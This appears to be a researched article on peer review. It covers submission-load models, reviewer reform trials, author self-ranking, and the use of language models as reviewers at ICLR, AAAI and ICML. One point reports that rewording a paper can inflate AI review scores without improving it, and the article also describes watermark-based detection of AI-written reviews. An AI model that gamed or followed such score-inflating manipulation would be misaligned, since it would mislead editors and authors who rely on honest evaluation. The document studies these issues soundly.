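| Standard deviation of review noise | Value of getting in, relative to cost | Share of papers submitted | Share of submissions accepted |
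|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55% | 37% |
| 2 | 5 | 66% | 31% |
| 1 | 10 | 74% | 27% |

Doubling the noise adds a fifth to the reviewers' work, even though nobody has written more papers. The weakest authors who now submit would have had a 16 percent chance of acceptance before, which was too low to make submitting worthwhile. The extra noise raises that chance to 20 percent. Doubling the value of acceptance has an even larger effect.

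Growth in submissions becomes a feedback loop if the extra work makes reviews less accurate, as editors ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones. The size of the effect depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the load grows. In one illustration, Bergstrom and Gross let the noise in reviews rise with the square root of the load. Doubling the value of acceptance then raises the share of papers submitted by about 20 percentage points directly, and the loop adds only about three more. They doubt that the loop would continue until every author submits every paper. They also find that noisier reviews can make the published papers better or worse on average.

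The model assumes a fixed number of places, which limits the loop because extra submissions raise the cutoff and discourage the weakest ones. That assumption fits a journal with limited space better than it fits NeurIPS, which accepted 24.5 percent of submissions in 2025, about the same share as in earlier years. A conference that accepts a constant share takes more papers as submissions grow. If the additional papers are weak, its cutoff falls, which encourages more weak submissions. The loop could therefore be stronger at such a conference than in the model.

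Better self-assessment by authors would have the opposite effect. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023), which models a similar choice, finds that reviewers have much more work when authors are unsure how good their papers are. It suggests that authors should get comments from colleagues before they submit.

### Trying again after a rejection

Authors can also submit the same paper repeatedly. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 percent chance with the other. If every rejected paper had that chance each time, the probability that at least one of three new committees would accept it is

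$$1 - (1 - 0.149)^3 = 0.384$$

or about 38 percent. But 14.9 percent is an average over papers of very different quality. Suppose a fifth of rejected papers were unlucky and have an even chance each time, while the rest have a chance of about 6 percent. The average is still 14.9 percent. After three tries, 87.5 percent of the unlucky papers are in, compared with 17 percent of the others, which gives 31 percent overall. Good papers tend to get in early and leave behind a weaker group, so the average chance falls with each round.

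A bell curve gives almost the same result. If the score model matches the 14.9 percent, the chance of acceptance is about 15 percent on the first new try, 11 percent on the second if the first fails, and 9 percent on the third if both fail. The chance of acceptance within three tries is therefore about 31 percent. Real authors may do better, since they can improve the paper or choose a less selective venue, but they may also give up.

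In that calculation, a conference that accepts 23 percent of submissions would eventually publish about 47 percent of papers if every rejected author tried three more times. It would also have to review each paper three times on average. At four months per round, the three extra rounds would take a year.

Bergstrom and Gross extend their model to several equally prestigious journals that share a fixed number of places. Resubmitted papers then compete with new ones, so the journals raise their cutoffs. Fewer authors decide to submit at all, but each of them submits more times, and the total number of submissions rises. In their example, the published papers are better than with a single journal, while authors and reviewers are worse off. Noise in review makes this worse because authors learn less from a rejection, and so have more reason to blame bad luck and try again.

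In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many journals as they like. Only authors with the best papers submit, and they keep trying until a journal accepts them. Since every submission is eventually published, review screens out weaker papers only by making the process unpleasant enough that their authors don't submit.

An editor can reduce the load on reviewers by rejecting more papers without review. In the model with one journal, this benefits authors, readers and reviewers, as long as the editor's judgement is reasonably accurate. But journals usually draw on the same reviewers. A journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the full benefit of the reports, while the resulting shortage of reviewers affects every journal. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect editors to send too many papers out for review.

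### How much extra load harms review

Two other models also assume that reviewing gets worse as the load grows, and their results depend heavily on the details. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026), doubling the noise in reviews lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22 percent. Tang and colleagues then consider a lottery that authors can choose to enter, in which the venue rejects some papers at random before review. Losing a few papers can improve the selection because reviewers judge the rest more accurately.

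The size of that gain depends on an assumption about how much noise falls when reviewers have fewer papers to read. In the model, noise is proportional to $w^\beta$, where $w$ is the share of submissions that reviewers have to read, and most of the results use $\beta = 8$. With that value, removing 10 percent of papers would cut the noise by 57 percent, since $0.9^8$ is 0.43. It's hard to believe that reviewers with nine papers instead of ten would be more than twice as accurate. With $\beta = 1$, the noise would fall by 10 percent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data for choosing $\beta$.

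You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, focus on checking claims. Two of the three authors are affiliated with a company that makes reviewing tools. In their model, reviewers can properly check only a share $q$ of papers and judge the rest by superficial signs. If claims arrive at twice the rate at which reviewers can check them, $q$ is one half. The correlation between scores and true value is then

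$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 r}}$$

where $r$ is the variance of the errors in superficial judgements divided by the variance of true value. With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the correlation is 0.89.

This formula probably overstates the correlation. It treats each score as a blend of a proper check and a superficial judgement, but You and colleagues say that each paper gets one or the other. In that case $(1-q)$ should not be squared, and the correlation falls to 0.82. The assumption that a checked paper always gets a perfectly accurate score is also generous.

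### Have reviews become worse?

The models don't show whether reviewing has in fact declined. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, first released in January 2026, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues looked for a decline in the quality of public reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences. They randomly sampled 1,000 reviews from nearly every year at each venue and used a language model to split each review into separate points.

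They then measured three qualities of a review, each in two ways. A substantial review is long and makes many points, an actionable one contains requests and suggestions that the authors can carry out, and a well-grounded one refers to particular parts of the paper. The average of the six measures correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with the ratings of three people who judged 100 reviews for their value to authors and editors.

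Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the quality of the median review at any of the three venues. The few clear year-to-year changes were small improvements, at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025. The worst tenth of reviews didn't get steadily worse either. The lowest-scoring review, which consists of the words "I will add it tomorrow", dates from 2019.

This is good evidence that reviewers' visible effort has not collapsed, but weaker evidence about their accuracy. A reviewer can write a long report, make specific requests, cite the right sections and still reach the wrong verdict. The measures might also miss a real decline if reviewers now use language models to write fuller reports with less thought. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of such tools.

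The sample also has gaps. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and ACL Rolling Review needs consent from authors and reviewers. If people are less willing to release poor reviews, the published reviews will be better on average than the full set. ICLR publishes everything, but the study left out withdrawn papers. The NeurIPS and ACL data begin in about 2021, so they would not show an earlier decline.

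The results still count against a strong form of the feedback loop. Submissions to ICLR grew more than twentyfold from 2017 to 2025, but the text of its reviews shows no clear deterioration. Huang also found no clear increase in the noise in its decisions, although the analysis could have missed a modest one. One reason may be that the number of reviewers grew too, which would have kept each reviewer's load from rising nearly as fast as submissions. These data end before the sharpest growth in submissions and before NeurIPS reached 30,709.

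Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that researchers could have more bad experiences even if the average review stays the same. If one review in 20 is careless, a conference with 10,000 reviews produces 500 careless ones. At that rate, ICLR 2026, which had 76,139 reviews, would have produced about 3,800.

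## Attempts to make human review more accurate

Organisers who want better decisions can collect more reviews, choose or train reviewers differently, change what reviewers see, or ask the authors for information. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but most trials measured how good the reviews looked, not whether the decisions were right.

### More reviews, or more discussion

The averaging formula predicts how much extra reviewers would help. The table assumes that a single review has a reliability of 0.29, the figure implied by the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, and that two committees each accept the top 23 percent of papers. The last column scales up the estimate by Arbuzov and colleagues that three two-hour reviews of every NeurIPS 2026 submission take 92 years of full-time work.

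| Reviews per paper | Reliability of the average | Accepted papers that a second committee would also accept | Years of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 49% | 92 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 59% | 184 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 69% | 368 |

Each doubling of the number of reviewers adds about ten percentage points, but the second doubling takes twice as many extra reviewers as the first. The calculation assumes that the extra reviewers are as good as the original three, which is optimistic for a conference that already struggles to recruit reviewers.

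Rejecting more papers early would free some reviewers. Boudreau describes a 2007 trial at *Annals of Neurology*, which randomly assigned 351 manuscripts either to compulsory outside review or to early screening, where editors could reject them without review. Editors rejected 69 percent of the second group this way. Submissions in that group averaged 0.7 reviewers and waited an average of 18 days for a decision, compared with 2.3 reviewers and 48 days under compulsory review. If the journal had assigned the freed reviewers to the remaining papers, each could have had about seven. It accepted 9.5 percent of submissions under early screening and 12.5 percent under compulsory review. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was too small to rule out that editors had rejected a quarter of the publishable papers.

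Discussion is another way to combine reviewers' opinions. In a 2012 study that Boudreau reviews, the Academy of Finland had two panels assess the same 65 grant proposals. Two members of each panel scored a proposal independently, and then the whole panel agreed on a score. The panels' agreed scores differed by at least two points on a six-point scale for 26 percent of proposals, compared with 14 percent for the averages of each panel's two initial scores. Averages tend to avoid extremes, which may explain part of the gap. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.23 by either method. The meetings therefore added no measurable reliability, although with so few proposals a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

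### Training, mentoring and checklists

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* made the most persistent attempt to train reviewers. In the larger of two trials that Callaham and colleagues published in 2002, editors sent some reviewers an example of an excellent review, along with ratings of their own reports and other reviewers' ratings. Over the next 22 months, these reviewers' average rating rose by 0.06 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.12 for reviewers who received nothing. Judging by the margins of error that Boudreau quotes, the feedback is unlikely to have raised ratings by more than about 0.3 points.

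The journal then tested a stronger intervention in a trial published in 2012. Half of 50 new reviewers could discuss each of their first three reports with an experienced reviewer of the same manuscript. Over four years, the mentored reviewers' reports scored an average of about 3.5 out of five, compared with about 3.4 for the others.

Schroter and colleagues tested short training for *BMJ* reviewers in 2004, in the same trial that produced the planted-error results described earlier. Boudreau counts the trial as another null result, but Schroter and colleagues reported a slight gain that did not last.

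These trials relied heavily on editors' ratings of the reports. A thorough, courteous report can earn a high rating and still reach the wrong verdict, so the ratings might not show whether accuracy rose or fell. Still, years of mentoring didn't produce reports that editors preferred, so a short online course seems unlikely to do much for accuracy.

Checklists require less of reviewers. In 2011, Cobo and colleagues gave some manuscripts an additional review based on reporting guidelines, and the revised papers improved modestly on particular items. Speich and colleagues (2023) only asked the usual reviewers to check a few basics, such as whether a paper explained how participants were assigned to groups, and this made no meaningful difference across hundreds of submissions. A checklist may work only if someone is assigned to go through it. Aczel and colleagues say that the reproducibility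 checklists used by some journals and leading AI conferences seem to encourage authors to share code and data, but that researchers have not studied their effects extensively.

### Recruiting reviewers by audition

In 2020, ICML tested junior researchers before choosing which ones to invite as reviewers. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes how 134 researchers from five leading US universities each reviewed one of 19 papers in a mock conference. The organisers invited the 52 who wrote the strongest reviews to review for the real conference, and assigned each of them a senior researcher for advice. Area chairs said that 30 percent of this group's reviews exceeded their expectations, compared with 14 percent of reviews from the main pool.

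The organisers did not test selection and mentoring separately. Mentoring had failed at the emergency-medicine journal, so selection is more likely to explain the result, and a person's first review may be a better guide to how well they review than how much they have published. But the comparison wasn't randomised. People who volunteer for a mock conference may be unusually keen, and area chairs may expect less of a junior reviewer. Nobody checked whether the new reviewers' scores were more accurate.

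### Hiding names and past rejections

Hiding authors' names can remove the advantage famous authors have, which adding reviewers would not do, but it doesn't seem to help reviewers find more errors. In the *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, reviewers who did not know the authors' names found about as many errors as those who did, and were less likely to recommend rejection. At the *American Economic Review*, by contrast, hiding names lowered acceptance rates.

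Boudreau argues that such trials can't show whether hiding authors' names makes decisions more accurate, since a name can be a real clue to quality. To find out, researchers would need to follow papers that one group of reviewers favoured and the other rejected, and see which did better.

Telling reviewers about a past rejection raises a similar problem. Some conferences require authors to declare earlier submissions. In the mock conference, Stelmakh and colleagues told a random half of the reviewers that the paper they were reviewing was a resubmission. Those reviewers scored it almost a point lower on a ten-point scale (margin of error 0.24 to 1.30). A real rejection is some evidence against a paper, but it is noisy, and reviewers who lower their scores because of it can repeat an earlier committee's mistake. Stelmakh suggests withholding the information until reviewers have submitted their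 first scores.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors know their work better than any reviewer, but they have a reason to exaggerate its merits. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), the statistician Weijie Su proposes a way around this for authors who submit several papers to the same conference. His method asks them only to rank their papers, then adjusts the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that ranking. He calls it the isotonic mechanism ("isotonic" means "keeping the same order").

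Suppose an author ranks three papers in the order A, B, C, and reviewers give them average scores of 5, 7 and 3. The mechanism looks for new scores $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$ that minimise

$$(r_A-5)^2+(r_B-7)^2+(r_C-3)^2$$

while keeping $r_A \geq r_B \geq r_C$. Only A and B are in the wrong order, so the mechanism replaces both scores with their average. The new scores are 6, 6 and 3. If C had scored 6.5 instead, averaging A and B would still leave C above them, so the mechanism would average all three and give each about 6.2.

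The author's total is the same before and after the adjustment, 15 points in the main example. Ranking one paper higher can therefore help it only at the expense of another. Su proves that an honest ranking gives the author the best expected result under three conditions:

- The author knows the true order of the papers. An author who is unsure does best by giving the most accurate ranking she can.
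- The errors in the reviewers' scores follow the same pattern whichever way the papers are ordered. This holds, for example, if the errors are independent and equally large on average.
- The author's benefit is a sum over her papers, and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before. Mathematicians call such a benefit function convex.

The third condition matters because a false ranking tends to pull scores closer together than an honest one does. Suppose an author has one outstanding paper and two borderline ones, which reviewers score at 9, 5 and 5. An honest ranking leaves these scores unchanged, but if the author ranks the outstanding paper last, all three become 6.33. If the author's benefit is the sum of the squared scores, the honest ranking yields 131 and the false one about 120. Su defends convexity by arguing that moving from a poster to a talk can help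 a paper more than moving from rejection to a poster.

But many authors just want as many acceptances as possible. If the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, the honest author in this example gets one paper in and the dishonest author gets all three. Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023) point out this weakness in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) suggests that it may matter less in practice. In its simulations, an author with two papers who cares only about acceptance usually still does better by being honest, unless the papers differ greatly in quality. Because review scores are so noisy, an author who ranks her best paper last also risks getting it rejected.

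Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter alternative. In its simplest form, the conference considers an author's papers in the order she ranked them, stops at the first rejection, and rejects the rest unread. An author who ranks a weak paper first therefore risks having all her papers rejected. In simulations based on ICLR data, a more lenient version reduced reviewing by about 20 percent without lowering the quality of the accepted papers. But an unlucky review of one paper can reduce the chances of every paper ranked below it, including papers with other co-authors.

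### What the ICML tests found

In 2023, ICML invited authors with more than one submission to rank their papers, and told them the rankings would not affect decisions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. They picked one review score per paper at random, adjusted it to fit the rankings, and measured how far it was from the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 19 to 23 percent, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

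Part of that gain would have come from any ranking, even a random one. When a ranking contradicts the scores, the mechanism averages the scores, which reduces noise. If a single review has a reliability of 0.30 and an author's two papers are unrelated in quality, a random ranking would cut the measured error by roughly 10 percent. The actual reduction for authors who ranked two papers was 15 percent. A fairer test of what authors know would compare their rankings with random ones.

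Authors' rankings of their own papers did contain some information. ICML accepted 38 percent of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26 percent of those they ranked lowest. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the highest-ranked papers also received about twice as many citations over 16 months, among both accepted and rejected papers. The citation gap held for papers with similar reviewer scores, so those scores can't explain it, but authors may have promoted their favourites more.

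The experiment does not show whether authors would rank their papers honestly if the rankings affected decisions. Only 30 percent of authors completed the survey, and 59 percent of respondents said they would be likely to give the same ranking in that case. A professor might, for example, favour a paper by a student who needs a publication to get a job. The method that reduced error most averages the adjusted scores from each co-author's ranking, but Su and colleagues say that it does not generally guarantee honesty. *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (2023) extends the guarantee of honesty to papers with several authors by dividing the papers into fixed groups and applying the rankings within each group. This uses less of the information in a long ranking.

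ICML adopted the averaging method for its 2026 conference, but only to help area chairs spot papers that might need a closer look. Organisers told the chair roughly how far each paper's adjusted score was from its original one. The chair could then recheck the reviews or recruit another reviewer. To avoid revealing the authors' opinion, the organisers did not say which score was higher. A chair could sometimes guess, since a very low score is much more likely to have been adjusted up than down.

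Using rankings only as a warning gives authors less reason to cheat and limits the harm if they do. It also limits the benefit, which depends on what chairs do with the warning. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) said in May that a randomised experiment was under way at the conference and that they expected to report results later in the year. Two of them helped to run the policy as ICML's integrity chairs, so an independent analysis would be valuable.

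Rankings can't help every paper equally. In 2023 only 24 percent of ICML authors had at least two submissions, although 77 percent of papers had at least one such author. Longer rankings also improve scores more, which could favour large laboratories. Su and colleagues found that splitting long rankings by topic made the gains more even and still reduced the error by about 21 percent. Rankings also don't correct for differences in scoring habits between fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) argues that an author who works in two areas provides only a little evidence about which one has harsher reviewers.

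### Reviewing the plan, and drawing lots

In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers therefore can't favor a study for having a significant result, and they can correct a flawed design before the study begins.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. A rate of 96 percent is implausible unless researchers or journals left out many failures. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because researchers chose which format to use and many of the registered reports were replications,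 which may have tested more doubtful claims. It is also weak evidence about whether reviewers judge a plan more accurately than a finished paper. The format suits experiments with a clear hypothesis and is of little use for a mathematical proof or an exploratory study.

Some funders use a partial lottery because reviewers can't rank borderline proposals. They reject the weak proposals, fund the clearly strong ones and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used random selection for one of its grant schemes since 2013.

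Using a lottery to choose among borderline proposals slightly reduces accuracy. Suppose panel scores have a reliability of 0.56 and a funder has money for 25 percent of proposals. It could fund the top 25 percent by score, or fund the top 15 percent and draw lots among the next 20 percent for the remaining places. If scores follow a bell curve, funded proposals would be better than the average proposal by a mean of 0.95 standard deviations without the lottery and 0.90 with it, a loss of about 5 percent of the gain from selecting by score. In return, the funder can skip long arguments over borderline cases, and prejudices that reviewers share don't affect which proposals in the lottery group are funded.

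A lottery among borderline proposals would also help researchers study peer review. Chance alone would decide which proposals got money, so researchers could attribute later differences between winners and losers to the funding. Ordinary comparisons of funded and unfunded applicants can't separate the effect of the money from the quality of the proposals.

### Do reforms change verdicts?

Boudreau finds that reforms change reviewers' behaviour more than their judgements, but this finding rests partly on trials that aimed only to speed up reviewing. At the *Journal of Public Economics*, shortening the deadline from six weeks to four cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, and adding a $100 reward cut it to 27. At *Critical Care Medicine*, offering $250 raised the share of invitations that produced a review from 42 to 50 percent. Neither journal's editors rated the reviews as noticeably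 better or worse.

Reviewers readily change their judgements when they receive different information. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School that Lane and colleagues published in 2022, reviewers scored grant proposals, saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own. Those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.75 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.43. Reviewers moved away from the invented scores in only 2 of 761 cases. Hiding a laureate's name or mentioning an earlier rejection has also changed reviewers' verdicts. Boudreau accepts that judgements depend on who reviews a paper and what information stands out to them, so his finding applies mainly to instruction, payment and deadlines.

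Reviewers can change their verdicts without making them more accurate. The scores in the Harvard experiment were invented, so following them could only add noise. Conversely, a reform that halved the noise in reviews could get the best papers accepted more often without changing the average score or the acceptance rate. Trials that compare only averages would miss that improvement.

Several trials have tested generic feedback and light mentoring, with little success. The results are much weaker evidence against reforms that give reviewers something new to work with, such as the data behind a paper and paid time to reanalyse it. Boudreau suspects that training fails because new knowledge is hard to judge, not because reviewers lack skill. If so, reforms could improve the detection of errors more than the ranking of good papers.

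A trial could easily miss a real improvement in how papers are ranked. Using six reviewers per paper instead of three should reduce the share of papers on which two committees disagree from about 23 percent to 19 percent. A trial that had two committees review 882 papers under each arrangement, for a total twice that of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, would still fail to detect that difference about one time in three, and most trials of reform have been far smaller.

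## AI systems as reviewers

People now use language models in peer review in three ways. A model can comment on a review that a person has written. It can write its own review, labelled as AI-generated, alongside the human ones. Or a reviewer can have a model write the review and submit it as their own.

### Comments on a human's review

ICLR tested the most cautious of these uses in a randomised trial in October and November 2024, during the reviewing for its 2025 conference. The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The figures here come from the preprint, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026.

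The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. About an hour after a selected review arrived, a system built on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 compared it with the paper and sent the reviewer private comments. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After learning that the paper already included results for one version, the reviewer asked about a newer one instead.

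Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The system sent nothing for 3,521 of the reviews selected for feedback, mostly because they needed no improvement, so the groups compared are not strictly random. Reviewers revised at least 22.4 percent of all the selected reviews, so the feedback raised the share by at least 13 percentage points. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

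The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of those with none. The true effect could range from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3.3. Average score changes did not differ significantly either. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, this was partly by design, since the system was meant to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against a paper.

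The system also rarely flagged reviewers' misunderstandings of a paper, because its designers allowed this only when it could quote a passage that proved the mistake. Most of its comments were requests for more detail. The result fits Boudreau's finding that reforms change what reviewers do more than what they conclude, but it does not show whether a tool that focused on factual mistakes would change more decisions.

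### An AI review for every paper

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave all 22,977 main-track submissions an AI review as well as human ones. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) explains that the system would receive only the anonymous PDF and that people would make every decision.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports a survey of authors and committee members. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. This summary of the survey comes from Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), who argue against AI-written reviews in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and had no reason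 to overstate their strengths.

Authors can often spot a false criticism of their own paper, so their opinions are some evidence of whether the AI reviews were accurate. But a survey can't show whether the reviews helped the committee choose better papers. Every submission received an AI review, so there was also no control group for measuring how the reviews affected decisions.

### Forty-five scientists judge the reviews

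Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, checked individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The 2,960 criticisms came from the journals' published reviews and from reviews by three AI models. The models worked from the version of each paper that its authors had posted before review. They could also read the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

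Forty-five scientists from matching fields then spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct. They rated the importance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, if it had any importance, judged whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages per paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Importance of the correct ones (0 to 2) | Correct, highly important and well supported |
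|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

All three models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important on average. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant.

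That lead is weaker evidence than it seems about which review is more useful. The researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper but set no limit for the humans, whose lists include small points such as typos. A limit helps when the measure is the share of criticisms that are excellent, because it encourages a reviewer to leave out minor ones, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. The scientists gave full marks to criticisms from the best human reviewers 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2 and 244 for the worst human reviewers. (These totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists sometimes judged the same paper.) An author would have received about twice as many excellent criticisms from the best human as from GPT-5.2, though spread through a longer report.

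The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, which could have influenced their judgements in either direction. Some of the papers and their reviews had been public since 2020, so the models may have seen them in training even though the publisher's sites were blocked. The scientists' judgements were also noisy. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 percent of the time. But kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28, because most criticisms were rated correct and chance agreement was therefore high. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic less sensitive to this imbalance, which gives 0.82.

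Every paper in the sample eventually appeared in a selective journal. The study tests only whether AI reviewers can criticise good papers, so it doesn't show whether they can recognise bad ones.

### What only one side found

Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82 percent of these to be correct, about the same as for the rest, though a somewhat smaller share were highly important. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46 percent of the humans' criticisms, and 59 percent of the human criticisms that earned full marks.

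The scientists' comments suggest why. They most often complained that AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's normal practices. GPT-5.2's review of a particle physics paper objected that it lacked the details outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis, but a specialist explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them. AI reviewers also described material as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5's review of an air-pollution study claimed that the authors had not corrected a known bias in their climate models, although the paper gave the correction in an equation.

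The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods, and also praised them for reading the code. Reviewing one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the formula in the text with the algorithm and the code, and showed that readers could not tell which version the authors had used. The scientist who judged that review said he did not check code regularly because it takes too long.

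AI reviewers also agreed with each other more often than human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and used a language model to decide which pairs made the same point. About 21 percent of pairs from two AI reviewers did, compared with about 3 percent of pairs from two humans. AI reviews contained about four criticisms and human reviews about nine, which exaggerates this sixfold gap because one shared point makes up a larger fraction of the pairs when reviews are short. At those lengths, each AI criticism matched roughly 0.9 criticisms in another AI review and each human criticism matched roughly 0.3 in another human review, which is still a threefold difference.

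This affects the earlier calculation of how many errors several readers catch together, because the result depends on how independently they read. One AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, and another human raised 26 percent. A single AI review therefore seems to add nearly as much variety to a panel as another human review, but a second and third add much less.

### AI reviews that reviewers submit as their own

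Kim and colleagues cite a global survey of more than 1,600 researchers in which over half of reviewers said they had used AI while reviewing, sometimes against the rules. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, produced the best-known estimate for a single conference. It classified 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899 of 75,800) as fully AI-generated.

The reliability of that figure depends on the detector's errors. Baumann and colleagues cite an evaluation that found almost no false positives among ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human reviews, that would explain fewer than 760 of the 15,899 flagged reviews. But the 2022 reviews don't show how well the detector handles the hardest cases, in which a person writes the criticisms and a model rewrites them. The 21 percent may include some of these.

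Baumann and colleagues also found 58 cases in which authors had publicly accused an ICLR 2026 reviewer of using AI. Pangram had labelled 50 of these reviews (86 percent) as fully AI-generated and two as fully human. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't measure Pangram's detection rate, because authors mostly notice the obvious cases. Not all of the 15,899 reviews broke a rule, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models when writing.

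ICML 2026 had a clearer rule and a more reliable test. Some reviewers worked under a policy that let them use language models to understand papers and polish reviews, and the rest under one that banned language models altogether. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to accept the ban. The organisers marked each submitted PDF so that a review generated from it would usually contain two phrases chosen at random for that paper. They then checked every match by hand. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

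ICML's organisers found 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke the ban. Many ICML papers have a "reciprocal reviewer", an author who reviews other papers in return for submitting. ICML rejected 497 papers because their reciprocal reviewers, 398 of the 506 people, had broken the ban. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. The first version of Agarwal and colleagues' post attributed the rejected papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, which the organisers corrected on 26 March.

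The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all ICML reviews. This figure isn't directly comparable to Pangram's 21 percent for ICLR, because ICML counted only reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, but divided by all reviews, including those under the permissive policy. Its method also mainly caught reviewers who gave a model the PDF and copied out the result. The 1 percent is therefore a minimum for one kind of violation, and does not measure the quality of the reviews.

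Undisclosed AI reviews can also make decisions less fair. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates at ICLR 2024. In a test by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 60 ICLR papers an average of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. If a score of 7.3 replaced one of four scores of 4.3, the paper's average would rise by 0.75 points, which could easily carry a borderline paper over the cutoff. Such increases add noise to the ranking because they depend on which reviewers a paper happens to get, whereas an equal increase for every paper would leave the ranking unchanged. Reviewers can, however, lower the AI's score before submitting it.

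### The case against AI-written reviews

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not let today's AI systems write reviews. Their case runs as follows.

1. Several reviews are worth more than one because different reviewers notice different things, and their mistakes partly cancel.
2. AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do, so their mistakes are more likely to be shared.
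3. AI scores predict a conference's decisions less well than human scores do.
4. Rewording a paper can raise its AI scores without improving the science.
5. A conference should therefore not use AI reviews until tests show that they preserve variety and resist manipulation, and even then researchers would need to agree on who is accountable for them.

AI reviews of different papers resembled one another much more than human reviews did in the researchers' own test, but only slightly more in practice. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how close the lists were, with 1 meaning identical in direction. In the test, GPT-5.1's reviews had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. All the AI reviews in the test were generated with the same instructions, whereas reviewers for ICLR 2026 could use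 any model and any instructions. Among the real ICLR reviews, the figures were 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The gap narrowed further when the researchers compared reviews of similar length.

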